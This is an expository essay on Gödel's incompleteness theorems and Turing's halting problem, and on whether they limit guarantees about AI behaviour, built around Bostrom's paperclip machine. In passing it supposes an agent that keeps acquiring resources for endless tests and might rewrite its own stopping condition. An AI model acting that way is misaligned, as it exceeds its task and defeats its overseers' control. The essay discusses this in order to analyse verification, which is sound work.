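# Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Turing's halting problem and the predictability of AI behaviour

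## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's halting problem concern the limits of mechanical reasoning. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system (roughly, a contradiction-free set of axioms and rules of proof) that includes basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Later writers have concluded from these results that nobody can guarantee that an artificially intelligent machine with a goal will complete its task, or that it will behave safely along the way.

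Haider makes the claim in a philosophical essay on containing AI. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, wants to use a theorem close to Turing's to teach computing students that guarantees about AI behaviour "can never be total". In a popular version, InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), the claim is that no AI could fully check another. These writers do not all mean the same thing, and the differences are easier to see in the example of a specific machine.

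### A machine that makes 32 paperclips

The example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined an artificial agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. In its simplest form the program for such a machine is five lines long:

```
made = 0
while made < 32:
    make_clip()
    made = made + 1
stop
```

The counter `made` starts at zero. The machine repeats the two indented lines as long as the counter is below 32, and `make_clip()` stands for bending and cutting the wire for one paperclip. We call this the counting machine. It *finishes* if it makes its 32 clips and then reaches the line `stop`. A machine that stops at clip 19 has stopped without finishing.

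Bostrom's own agent was more troublesome. It maximises expected utility, meaning that it always takes the action with the best average result by the measure of its goal. After the 32nd clip it could spend some resources on testing whether the clips met the specification, then run a second batch of tests, then a third. Each test would add less than the one before. But as long as no other action had a higher expected utility, the agent would go on testing, and go on acquiring resources for more tests. In code, this re-testing machine has an extra loop in front of the last line:

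```
while value(test_again) > value(stop):
    test_again()
stop
```

Nothing in Bostrom's reasoning here appeals to Gödel or Turing. The trouble comes from what the agent maximises.

An obvious repair is to let the machine stop once it is sure enough, at some probability *p* short of certainty. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a worry about this: must the machine then make sure that it really is *p* certain, and then make sure of that, and so on without end? The post's answer is no. The machine only has to *be* in the state that the stopping condition describes, and it needs no further knowledge that it is in that state. The threshold machine looks like this:

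```
while probability(32 good clips) < 0.999:
    test_again()
stop
```

Commenters on the post replied that a machine able to rewrite its own code might not leave such a line in place.

### Three readings of the claim

"Nobody can guarantee that the machine will finish" can mean any of the following.

- *There is no general checker.* A general checker would be a single program that takes the code of any machine whatever and always gives the right verdict, "finishes" or "does not finish". On this reading, whatever checker anyone writes, there is some machine on which it gives a wrong verdict or none.
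- *No particular machine can have a guarantee.* Take one machine, say the counting machine with its five lines. On this reading no proof that it will finish exists, however long anyone looks for one, and the same goes for every other machine with a goal. Milder versions restrict this to machines above some level of ability.
- *Machines will in fact behave erratically.* The machine will wander off, get stuck in a loop, or give up at clip 19.

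A "guarantee" here is a proof, from stated assumptions, that a particular machine has a certain property. For the counting machine, the assumptions would include a supply of wire, a supply of power, and a `make_clip()` that always completes its clip. A million successful runs would make failure on the next run look very unlikely, but they would not be a guarantee in this sense.

"You can't prove that it will finish" can mean either that no general checker exists or that a particular machine can have no guarantee, so the two claims are easily confused. The first means that every checker fails on some machine, though a different checker may handle that machine perfectly well. The second means that every checker fails on this one machine. The same difference separates "for every examiner there is some pupil who can fool him" from "there is some pupil who can fool every examiner". The reading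 about erratic behaviour differs from both because it concerns what machines do, not what anyone can prove. A machine might finish on every run without anybody ever finding out why.

Turing's theorem is about whether one program can handle all programs, and Gödel's is about whether one formal system can settle all statements of arithmetic. Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that these limits concern guarantees across all inputs, or within a specified proof system, and do not make every individual instance unsolvable. So the theorems bear directly on a checker that would work for every program, and people on both sides of the argument accept that no such checker exists.

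The dispute is over whether anyone can guarantee how a particular machine will behave, and whether machines will in fact go wrong. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue that a sufficiently general AI will run into true statements that it cannot prove, will have to fall back on heuristics, and so may act unpredictably. King's College London, where the senior author works, made a stronger claim in its summary, that such a system will "inevitably" explore behaviours that nobody planned for. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge took the opposite side in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to an earlier paper of this kind. It argued that the theorems rule out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular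 programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) hold that no method can decide for every AI model whether it is aligned, but that people can build AIs with proven alignment out of proven parts.

### Programs and machines

A *program* is a finite text of exact instructions, and its *input* is the data it works on. Whether a program stops can depend on its input. For example, a program that keeps subtracting 2 from a number until it reaches exactly 0 stops if given 8 but runs forever if given 7. The question "does it stop?" is therefore about a program together with a particular input. For a paperclip machine with a camera, the input would include whatever the camera picks up.

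Turing needed an exact definition of a computer before he could prove anything about what computers cannot do. A *Turing machine* follows a finite table of rules and works on an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves, and which rules apply next. For example, a machine needs only two rules to erase a row of 1s. If it reads a 1, it erases it and moves right, and if it reads a blank, it stops. The unlimited tape is an idealisation, since every real computer has limited memory.

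A machine or programming language is *universal*, or Turing-complete, if it can run any program when given the program's code and enough memory. Nearly all programming languages, including Python, are universal, but a pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies is not. According to a line that CSER quotes from the paper it was answering, a person with paper, pencil and rubber who follows instructions strictly is also universal. A program written in a universal language need not itself be universal. For example, the counting machine would still do only one thing if it were written in Python.

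The *Church-Turing thesis*, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* also uses this common wording. A computation is effective if a person could in principle do it with pencil and paper, by following a finite number of exact instructions that require no ingenuity and always end with the right answer. Long division is an example. Nobody has proved the thesis as a theorem, because "effective" is an informal notion. The main evidence for it is that rival definitions of computation, some of which look nothing like a machine with a tape, all cover exactly the same functions.

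The Church–Turing thesis is why a theorem about Turing machines applies to AI. It implies that if no Turing machine can do a certain job, then no algorithm can, whatever language it is written in and whatever chip it runs on. A neural network running on digital hardware is an algorithm in this sense. But the thesis is narrower than it is often taken to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the claims about physics or the mind that now go under its name are "at best very distant relatives" of what Church and Turing proposed.

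### Questions that a program can settle

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if a single program stops with the right answer for every input. "Does this program stop within its first 1,000 steps?" is decidable because we can run the program for 1,000 steps and check whether it has stopped.

The notion only has a point for questions with infinitely many cases. Take a single case: does the re-testing machine, on one fixed input, ever stop? Now write two one-line programs, one that prints "yes" and one that prints "no". One of them is right, so the question counts as decidable, even if nobody has any idea which of the two to trust. "Undecidable" is thus never a description of one machine on one input. (Logicians also say that a formal system leaves a statement *undecided* when it proves neither the statement nor its negation. That is a different idea, and it does apply to single statements.)

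A question is *confirmable* if some program eventually outputs "yes" in every true case and never in a false one, though in false cases it may run for ever. Textbooks call such questions "computably enumerable" or "recognisable". "Does this program ever stop?" is confirmable because we can run the program and answer yes when it stops. Until then, an observer who only waits cannot tell whether it will run for ever or just needs another hour. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares this to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds. A program that decides a question, by contrast, always stops, even if a case takes a billion years. The *halting problem*, the question whether a given program ever stops on a given input, is confirmable, but Turing showed that it is not decidable.

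Theorists show that one question is at least as hard as another by using a *reduction*, a mechanical translation of the second question into the first that preserves the answer. Pérez-Acle describes a program that first tries to solve a puzzle and opens a safe only if it succeeds, so it opens the safe exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always tell whether a program will open the safe could also always tell whether a puzzle has a solution, by writing the puzzle into such a program. Dougherty advises students to ask what each reduction preserves and what it loses. This one preserves the yes-or-no answer but does not account for how likely anyone is to write such a program.

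### Proofs

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of proof for which a machine can check whether a given text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and reasoning by induction. The list of axioms may be infinite, as long as a program can write it out one axiom after another. As Wolchover (2026) explains in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, Gödel's theorems rule out a system of this kind from which all mathematical truths follow.

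A *proof* is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Suppose a system has the axioms "every machine that has made 32 clips stops" and "this machine has made 32 clips". A rule of logic then yields "this machine stops", and the three lines together are a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, but finding one may not be. Pérez-Acle compares such evidence to a receipt that is quick to check but may take forever to find. Still, a program could go through every possible text in order of length and output "yes" when it reaches a proof of a given statement. "Can this system prove that statement?" is therefore always a confirmable question, which is one link between Gödel's subject and Turing's.

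A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A system that proves both "the counting machine stops" and "the counting machine never stops" is inconsistent. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement. A system whose only axiom is "the counting machine stops after 31 clips" is consistent, because nothing in it contradicts the axiom, but it is not sound, because the axiom is false.

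A checker can also be sound, meaning that it outputs "finishes" only for machines that do finish, even if it gives no verdict on most of the machines it is given. Writing a sound checker is easy, because a checker that never outputs anything is sound. A general checker would have to give a correct verdict on every machine.

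## What Gödel proved in 1931

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert wanted to rewrite mathematics as formal systems and prove them consistent by elementary reasoning that nobody could doubt. Two systems already seemed large enough to hold all known mathematics: the *Principia Mathematica* of Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory. Gödel's *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) showed that axioms as rich as these leave some questions in their own notation unsettled, including fairly simple ones about whole numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, he came upon the result in 1930 while attempting a consistency proof of the kind Hilbert wanted.

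### The two theorems and their conditions

In its modern form the first theorem runs as follows.

If a formal system F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then some statement in the language of F can be neither proved nor disproved in F.

F is a formal system only if a program can list its axioms and check its proofs, and the theorem depends on this. If every true statement of arithmetic were taken as an axiom, the resulting system would be consistent and leave nothing undecided, but no program could tell which statements were axioms. The theorem also requires F to be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language and so leaves nothing undecided.

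Very little counts as "enough arithmetic". Robinson arithmetic is sufficient. It has seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and it doesn't include reasoning by induction. A system about something other than numbers also qualifies if Robinson arithmetic can be translated into it, as it can be into set theory.

The second theorem concerns what F can establish about itself.

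> If F is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic, F cannot prove that F is consistent.

The extra ingredient is a limited form of induction, and Peano arithmetic has more than enough for both theorems.

Gödel's own version was narrower. He assumed omega-consistency, a property stronger than consistency. The American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. Gödel also worked with one particular system and its extensions. A theorem about every formal system became possible only after Turing, Church and Gödel had defined exactly what a mechanical procedure is.

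### Turning proofs into numbers

The proof depends on a way of talking about formulas and proofs inside arithmetic, which seems to be only about numbers. Gödel gave each basic sign a code number: 1 for "0", 3 for "S" (meaning "the number after"), 5 for "not", 7 for "or", 9 for "for all", and 11 and 13 for the two brackets. Variables have their own codes. He coded a row of signs by taking the prime numbers in order, raising each to the code of the corresponding sign, and multiplying the results. For example, S0, the system's name for the number 1, has the code 2³ × 3¹ = 24, and SS0, the name for 2, has the code 2³ × 3³ × 5¹ = 1,080.

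Since every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the signs from the code by factoring it. A proof is a row of formulas, so the same method gives it a number too, with the codes of the formulas as the exponents. These numbers are very large, but nobody has to write them out. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, introducing an English translation of Gödel's paper, compared the method to Descartes's use of coordinates, which turned theorems about points into theorems about numbers.

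This coding turns facts about proofs into facts about arithmetic. Gödel built up to provability through 46 definitions, each using only earlier ones. The first defines "x is divisible by y". Later ones define the numerical counterparts of "x is a formula" and "x is an axiom". The 45th defines "x is a proof of y", which holds when x is the code of a proof of the formula whose code is y. The 46th defines "y is provable", meaning that some number x is a proof of y.

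Every search that the first 45 definitions call for has an upper limit, so a program can always finish the check. The search in the 46th has no limit, because a proof of y could be any length. In the terms of the previous section, "x is a proof of y" is decidable, while "y is provable" is in general only confirmable.

Gödel also showed that these checks can be done within the system. If a specific number is the code of a proof of a given formula, the system can prove that it is, and if the number is not, the system can prove that too. The checks are calculations like 2 + 2 = 4, but much longer.

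### The undecided sentence

Consider formulas with one blank, such as "y is even". Putting a number in the blank gives a statement, and nothing prevents that number from being the code of the formula itself. If "y is even" had the code 5,000, filling the blank with its own code would give "5,000 is even". Gödel did this with a less innocent formula, which we can call A:

> No number encodes a proof of the statement formed by putting y in the blank of formula number y.

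This is a statement about numbers with a blank at y, since the coding has turned "proof", "formula" and "fills the blank" into arithmetic. It therefore has a code of its own. Call that code *p*, and put *p* in the blank. The result is the Gödel sentence, G:

> No number encodes a proof of the statement formed by putting the number *p* in the blank in formula number *p*.

Formula number *p* is A, and filling the blank in A with *p* gives G. So G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

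People usually describe G as a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Gödel described it similarly, but added in a footnote that this is not circular. The sentence is about whatever formula results from a certain calculation, and one finds that this formula is G only by doing the calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious, noting that the system proves that G and "G is unprovable" are either both true or both false, which does not give them the same meaning.

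Suppose the system proved G. Then some number *n* would be the code of the proof, and the system could prove "*n* is a proof of G". But it could also derive from G that no number is a proof of G, and therefore that *n* is not. These two results contradict each other, so if the system is consistent, it does not prove G.

For the other half of the proof, suppose that the system proves the negation of G, which amounts to "some number is a proof of G". We have just seen that no number is, so the system also proves "0 is not a proof of G", "1 is not a proof of G", and so on for every number. This is not strictly a contradiction, because no finite selection of these statements yields one. But Gödel's assumption of omega-consistency rules out exactly this situation, so under that assumption the system does not prove the negation of G either, and G is undecided.

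Rosser removed the extra assumption by changing the sentence. Rosser's sentence R is true exactly when, for every proof of R, there is a proof of the negation of R with a smaller code. If a consistent system proved R, with a proof coded *n*, it could check that no number below *n* codes a proof of the negation, and so prove the negation. If it proved the negation, with a proof coded *m*, it could check that no number up to *m* codes a proof of R. Any proof of R would then have a code larger than *m*, so the system could prove R. In both cases the system would prove R and its negation, so a consistent system can prove neither. Both checks stop at a known number, which is why plain consistency is enough.

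If the system is consistent, G is true, because the system has no proof of G and G is true exactly when there is no such proof. If we add G to the axioms, the enlarged system proves it in one line. But the enlarged system has more proofs, so "is a proof of" is a different relation between numbers, and repeating the construction produces a new undecided sentence. Adding the negation of G instead gives a system that is still consistent but not sound, since one of its axioms is false.

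### Why the system cannot vouch for itself

The second theorem follows from the first half of that argument, which showed that if F is consistent, then F does not prove G. The reasoning used only ordinary arithmetic, so a system with enough arithmetic can reproduce it. F can therefore prove "if F is consistent, then G". Here "F is consistent" is an arithmetical statement, for example that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If F could also prove "F is consistent", it would prove G in one more step. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so it cannot prove its own consistency.

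Gödel only outlined this proof, and Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays published the first full version in 1939. The result depends on how one writes the consistency statement. The theorem holds when the statement expresses consistency in the ordinary way. But if a proof counts only when it has no rival in Rosser's sense, F can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 counts.

A proof in F of F's own consistency would not be very reassuring, because an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency too. Gödel's result damaged Hilbert's programme because a system that cannot prove even its own consistency cannot prove the consistency of a stronger system built on top of it. Still, Gödel wrote that his result represented "no contradiction of the formalistic standpoint of Hilbert", since there might be elementary proofs that the system in question cannot express. Rachael Alvir, a logician at the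 University of Waterloo, told Wolchover that she was shocked to find this passage, because she had always heard that Gödel killed the programme.

### Unprovable in one system

The first theorem is always about proof in some particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the common summary that some truths cannot be proved a misunderstanding. Any statement that one system leaves undecided is provable in another, if only trivially, by making it an axiom. Often there is a less trivial proof. Gödel noted that his undecided sentences become provable in systems that allow sets of a higher type, such as sets of sets of the objects that the original system describes. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and so it also proves the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic.

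The German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using assumptions much weaker than those of set theory. The proof uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω², ω^ω and so on. A sequence of ordinals that keeps getting smaller must end after finitely many steps, however high it starts. Gentzen attached an ordinal to each proof in Peano arithmetic and showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. A proof of a contradiction would therefore produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. The ordinals needed all lie below one called ε₀. Apart from the principle that descending sequences of these ordinals must end, the argument is elementary, so by Gödel's second theorem Peano arithmetic cannot prove that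 principle. Someone who seriously doubted Peano arithmetic might doubt the principle too, but it is fairly concrete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts it as acceptable even to mathematicians who are sceptical of full set theory.

Gödel's sentence is artificial, and its truth is of little interest in itself. A more natural example comes from the British mathematician Reuben Goodstein. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in the same way, using powers of 3, then replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 120 million digits. Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris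 proved that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

So a program that takes a number, follows Goodstein's rule and stops at 0 will stop on every input. We know this from Goodstein's proof, which uses ordinals. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program stops for any single starting number, since a record of the finished calculation would be a proof, but it cannot prove the general statement that the program stops for all of them.

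Incompleteness still matters to mathematicians. The standard axioms of set theory are more than sufficient for ordinary mathematics, but if they are consistent, they cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. Proving the remaining truths would require axioms that mathematicians do not currently regard as beyond question. It has been hard to say how often this matters in practice. *Incompleteness ex machina* (2019) lists P versus NP (the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) among the famous problems that might turn out to be undecided.

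People disagree about whether there are questions that no acceptable system could ever settle. Alvir told Wolchover that the theorems alone cannot answer this, and that they show mathematics to be wider than Hilbert thought, not limited. Juliette Kennedy, a logician at the University of Helsinki, took them to mean that our attempts to master the conceptual order will always fail, in mathematics or in any other domain. Her claim about mathematics fairly describes what Gödel proved, if mastering mathematics means deriving all of it from one list of axioms. Her claim about other domains does not follow from the theorems, which apply to a subject only once someone has put it into a formal system with enough arithmetic.

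### Systems that leave nothing undecided

The theorems do not apply to some formal systems. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is *complete*, meaning that it proves or disproves every statement in its language. Thoralf Skolem did the same for multiplication without addition. Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers is complete even with both operations, and that elementary Euclidean geometry is also complete.

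Gödel's method of coding proofs does not work in Tarski's theory of the real numbers. The method needs the whole numbers, and although the real numbers include them, no formula in the theory's language picks them out from the rest. Presburger's system has the whole numbers but cannot express the products that the coding needs.

A complete formal system is also decidable, because a search through all possible proofs must eventually find a proof of any given statement or of its negation. Much of what we want to know about machines can be expressed in such systems. The claim that a counter starting at 0 and going up by 1 will reach 32 needs only addition, so Presburger's system covers the counting machine's loop. If polynomial equations describe a robot arm and a fence, whether the arm can reach past the fence is a question about real numbers that Tarski's procedure can answer, though perhaps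 not quickly.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts this for what he calls narrow AI. He argues that artificial general intelligence is different because any framework fit for reasoning about a machine that can compute anything computable must contain Peano arithmetic. The framework would therefore be incomplete, and some machine may be safe even though its safety can't be proved within the framework.

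### What the theorems concern in an AI

Gumbau Mezquita is right that there are such machines, and it is easy to describe one. Take this program:

```
n = 0
while not contradiction(n):
    n = n + 1
stop
```

Here `contradiction(n)` checks whether *n* is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. The program runs forever if Peano arithmetic is consistent and stops otherwise. A paperclip machine could run this search in the background and straighten out all its clips if the search ever stops. Such a machine would never straighten a clip. Gödel's second theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, but Gentzen's argument does.

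As the example shows, the theorems bear on a machine's behaviour only when someone reasons about the machine from a fixed set of axioms and those axioms leave a statement about it undecided. We got such a statement here by building the consistency of the axioms into the machine's program. By contrast, Peano arithmetic proves that the counting machine finishes, given that each call of `make_clip()` completes a clip. For a large AI system, someone would have to show that the particular statement in question is undecided, and not just that the axioms leave some statement undecided, since that is true of every framework of this strength.

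The reasoner could also be the AI itself. Zhang describes an AI that proves claims from a fixed rulebook, and notes that searching faster will not find a proof that does not exist under those rules. This limits which statements the machine can derive, but it does not make the machine malfunction. A theorem-proving program given an hour to work on a statement its rules leave undecided will search for an hour and report that it found no proof, as it would for many provable statements with long proofs. Whether the machine then asks for help, guesses or continues its task depends on the rest of its program. The second theorem has a more specific consequence for a machine that has to rely on its own proofs, or on those of a copy, and a later result called Löb's theorem makes this precise.

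Most of a working machine's information does not come from axioms. The web page *Gödel's Theorem* notes that deduction from axioms is far from our only source of knowledge and is not even very common in the sciences. When the threshold machine measures its clips and calculates a probability of 0.999 that all 32 are good, the estimate depends on the gauge and on past clips, so a Gödel sentence does not prevent the machine from making it.

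The Swedish logician Torkel Franzén spent years collecting claims of this sort. His *Gödel on the net* reported that people invoked the theorem daily in online discussions of politics, religion and hip-hop, sometimes "just to whack people over the head with it". *Incompleteness Everywhere* attributes this partly to the fact that "complete", "consistent" and "system" are everyday words as well as technical ones. The two meanings are easy to confuse when the subject is a machine with a task. An incomplete formal system leaves statements undecided, and an inconsistent one proves contradictions. Neither term means that a machine leaves a job unfinished or behaves differently from one day to the next.

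*Incompleteness Everywhere* is a chapter of Franzén's 2005 book on the uses and abuses of Gödel's theorem. The philosopher Zach, who reviewed the book, describes misreadings that range from silly to subtle. One of the silly ones is that the Bible must be either inconsistent or incomplete. The Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic, so the theorem does not apply to it. The physicists Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking made the more respectable claim that there can never be a complete theory of physics, since any such theory would contain arithmetic. Franzén replied that the incompleteness lies in the arithmetical part, and that the theorem does not show any gaps in the theory's description of the physical world.

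The same reply applies to a paperclip machine. A formal description of its motors and wire may include enough arithmetic to be incomplete and still determine exactly where the arm will be at every moment. Zach thought that Franzén sometimes made such arguments too quickly, and that the theorems can be usefully applied once the question is precise enough. In physics, that means asking what counts as a physical statement and what we would expect a theory to prove. For an AI, one would have to name the axioms and state the claim about the machine that they supposedly leave undecided.

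## What Turing proved in 1936, and the halting problem

Turing's results are about machines directly, whereas Gödel's theorems bear on a machine only through the axioms that someone uses to reason about it. Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) does not state the halting problem or contain the word "halt", and its machines are supposed to run for ever. Textbooks nevertheless usually sum up his results by saying that he proved the halting problem undecidable. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) collects eleven statements of this kind, one by Hamkins himself, and compares them with Turing's paper.

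### Machines that are meant to run for ever

Turing wanted to define exactly which real numbers a machine can calculate. The digits of a number such as π never end, so a machine that calculates π properly never finishes. His machines print the binary digits 0 and 1 as output, which stays on the tape, and all other symbols as rough notes, which the machine may erase. The first machine in the paper prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end.

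Turing called a machine *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many digits and *circular* if it prints only finitely many. A circular machine may reach a position for which its table has no rule, or it may go on moving and making notes without ever printing another digit. Only the circle-free machines worked as intended, so the first question Turing proved undecidable, whether a given machine is circle-free, asks whether it will keep doing its task for ever. For a paperclip machine with a standing order to make clips and an endless supply of wire, the corresponding question is whether it will ever stop producing clips.

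Even a very short program can make this hard to answer. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that looks for twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers 2 apart, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19:

```
n = 3
repeat for ever:
    if prime(n) and prime(n + 2):
        print 1
    n = n + 2
```

If there are infinitely many twin primes, this program is circle-free. If there is a last pair, the program prints its last digit on reaching it, then searches ever larger numbers without printing another. Turing would call the program "circular" in that case, which is misleading, because it would test a new number every time rather than go round in a circle.

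Nobody knows which of the two it is, but mathematicians have answered the question for similar programs. In 2013 Yitang Zhang showed that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes are at most 70 million apart. James Maynard lowered this bound to 600 and Polymath, a large collaboration, lowered it to 246, as Stadlmann (2026) reports in *Bounded gaps between primes*, where she lowers it to 240. 韩 (2026) reports in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* that the statistician Weijie Su, working with an internal OpenAI model, reached 186. So if we change the program to print a digit for each pair of neighbouring primes at most 186 apart, we know that it is circle-free. Before 2013 nobody could prove this for any fixed distance.

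The question is still open for a distance of 2, and Su thought a solution was far off. Current methods pick out numbers that are likely to be prime. Lewulis (2026) writes in *Clusters of primes revisited* that picking out primes alone, even for pairs, would take arithmetical information "well beyond our reach".

### Why no checker can find all the circle-free machines

Turing began by giving every machine a number, much as Gödel had done with formulas. He wrote out a machine's table in a standard form and replaced each letter with a digit. The machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has a 47-digit number. This numbering allows one machine to work on the description of another. Turing used this idea to design a universal machine, which can imitate any machine from its description.

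Suppose there is a checker that correctly classifies every machine as circular or circle-free. Turing combined the checker with the universal machine to build another machine, which we can call the diagonal machine. It goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses the checker to test whether each one belongs to a circle-free machine. If not, it moves on to the next number. When it finds the first circle-free machine, it imitates that machine until the first digit appears, and prints that digit. For the second circle-free machine it prints the second digit, for the third the third, and so on.

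Every stage of this work finishes, because the checker always produces a result and a circle-free machine eventually prints any given digit. So the diagonal machine prints infinitely many digits and is circle-free.

But the diagonal machine also has a number, which it eventually reaches. The checker has to classify the machine as circle-free. If it is the 500th circle-free machine on the list, it must now find its own 500th digit by imitating itself. The imitation runs through the first 499 digits, reaches the same number, and must again imitate itself to find the 500th. The 500th digit never appears, so the diagonal machine is circular. Since it cannot be both circular and circle-free, the checker does not exist.

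Turing knew of a shorter proof, in which the machine prints the opposite of each digit it finds. Its output then differs somewhere from that of every circle-free machine, including itself. He considered this proof perfectly sound but worried that it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

### Will it ever print a 0?

Turing next asked whether a checker could tell, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Hamkins and Nenu call this the printing problem. Printing a 0 can stand for any single event a machine might cause, like opening a safe.

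Suppose there is a printing checker, and let M be any machine. A first variant of M does everything M does, except that it prints some other mark in place of M's first 0. A second variant replaces the first two 0s, a third replaces the first three, and so on. M prints infinitely many 0s exactly when each of these machines, including M itself, prints at least one 0.

Next, we write a searcher, a program that runs the checker on M and each of the variants in turn, and prints a 0 if the checker ever reports that one of them never prints 0. We don't need to run the searcher, only to use the checker to find out whether the searcher would ever print a 0. If it wouldn't, M prints infinitely many 0s, and if it would, M doesn't. The same method works for 1s, and a machine that prints infinitely many digits must print infinitely many 0s or infinitely many 1s. So we could use a printing checker to determine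 which machines are circle-free, and Turing had just shown that no program can do that.

### The Entscheidungsproblem

The printing problem led Turing to his result on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, the "decision problem" of his paper's title. Hilbert and his student Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a method for deciding whether any given formula is provable in what is now called first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there is".

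For each machine, Turing wrote a formula expressing the claim that if the machine starts with a blank tape and follows its table, a 0 appears on some square at some step. If the machine prints a 0, its run up to that point is finite, and Turing showed how to turn the record of that run into a proof of the formula. Conversely, if the formula is provable, it is true, so the machine prints a 0. A method for deciding whether a formula is provable would therefore solve the printing problem. Since that problem is unsolvable, no such method exists. Church had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier with a different proof.

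Turing distinguished his result from Gödel's. Gödel had found statements that a particular system neither proves nor disproves. Turing showed that no general method can tell which formulas are provable, although a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any formula that has one. He also mentioned that people had already solved the decision problem for many restricted classes of formulas, and his theorem does not affect those solutions.

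### How halting came into it

Turing's machines were meant to run for ever, which the American logician Stephen Kleene found inconvenient for working with functions of whole numbers, where one wants a single answer. In lectures from 1941 onwards, he used machines that calculate one value and then stop (Petzold, 2007, *Turing and the Halting Problem*). Under Kleene's convention, unlike Turing's, a machine that ran for ever had failed.

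Kleene proved in his 1952 textbook that no algorithm can tell, for every machine and every starting situation, whether the machine eventually stops. Martin Davis, another American logician, began using the phrase "halting problem" in lectures at about the same time, and it first appeared in print in his 1958 book. Some historians also credit Davis with the theorem, but Hamkins and Nenu give Kleene priority.

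They suspect that some people credit Turing because they have misread "circular" as "never stops". They still accept that Turing *essentially* proved the theorem, since halting and printing are nearly the same problem. A halting question becomes a printing question if the program is changed to print a special symbol just before it stops. A printing question becomes a halting question if the program is changed to stop as soon as it prints the symbol. Paulson notes in *On Turing machines* that the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, in a letter published in 1965, mentioned that Turing had told him a proof for halting itself.

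The history matters for AI because some machines do their job by finishing and others by continuing to run. The machine with 32 clips to make should stop, but a machine that regulates a power grid should keep running, which raises Turing's original question of whether a machine will go on producing output forever.

### Why "for ever" is harder than "ever"

Circle-freeness and halting are both undecidable, but circle-freeness is harder. Hamkins and Nenu explain the difference by the logical form of the two questions. A program halts if *there is* a step at which it stops, so anyone who sees it reach that step knows that it halts. A program is circle-free if *for every* number *n there is* a step by which it has printed *n* digits. No amount of watching can settle this, because a program that has printed a million digits may never print another, and one that has printed nothing for a long time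 may still start again.

Anyone who could recognise circle-free programs could also solve the halting problem. Given any program, they could write a second one that runs the first and, if the first stops, prints 1s forever. The second program is circle-free exactly when the first one stops.

A halting checker, however, would not be enough to decide circle-freeness. Suppose we had one and used it on the clip machine with the standing order. After each clip, we could ask whether the machine will ever make another, because this is the same as asking whether a copy modified to stop at its next clip will ever halt. If there is a last clip, we will get the answer "no" after it. If the machine makes clips for ever, we will get "yes" every time and never be able to confirm that it will go on for ever. Hamkins and Nenu show that no cleverer use of the checker would solve this problem, so circle-freeness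 is strictly harder than halting.

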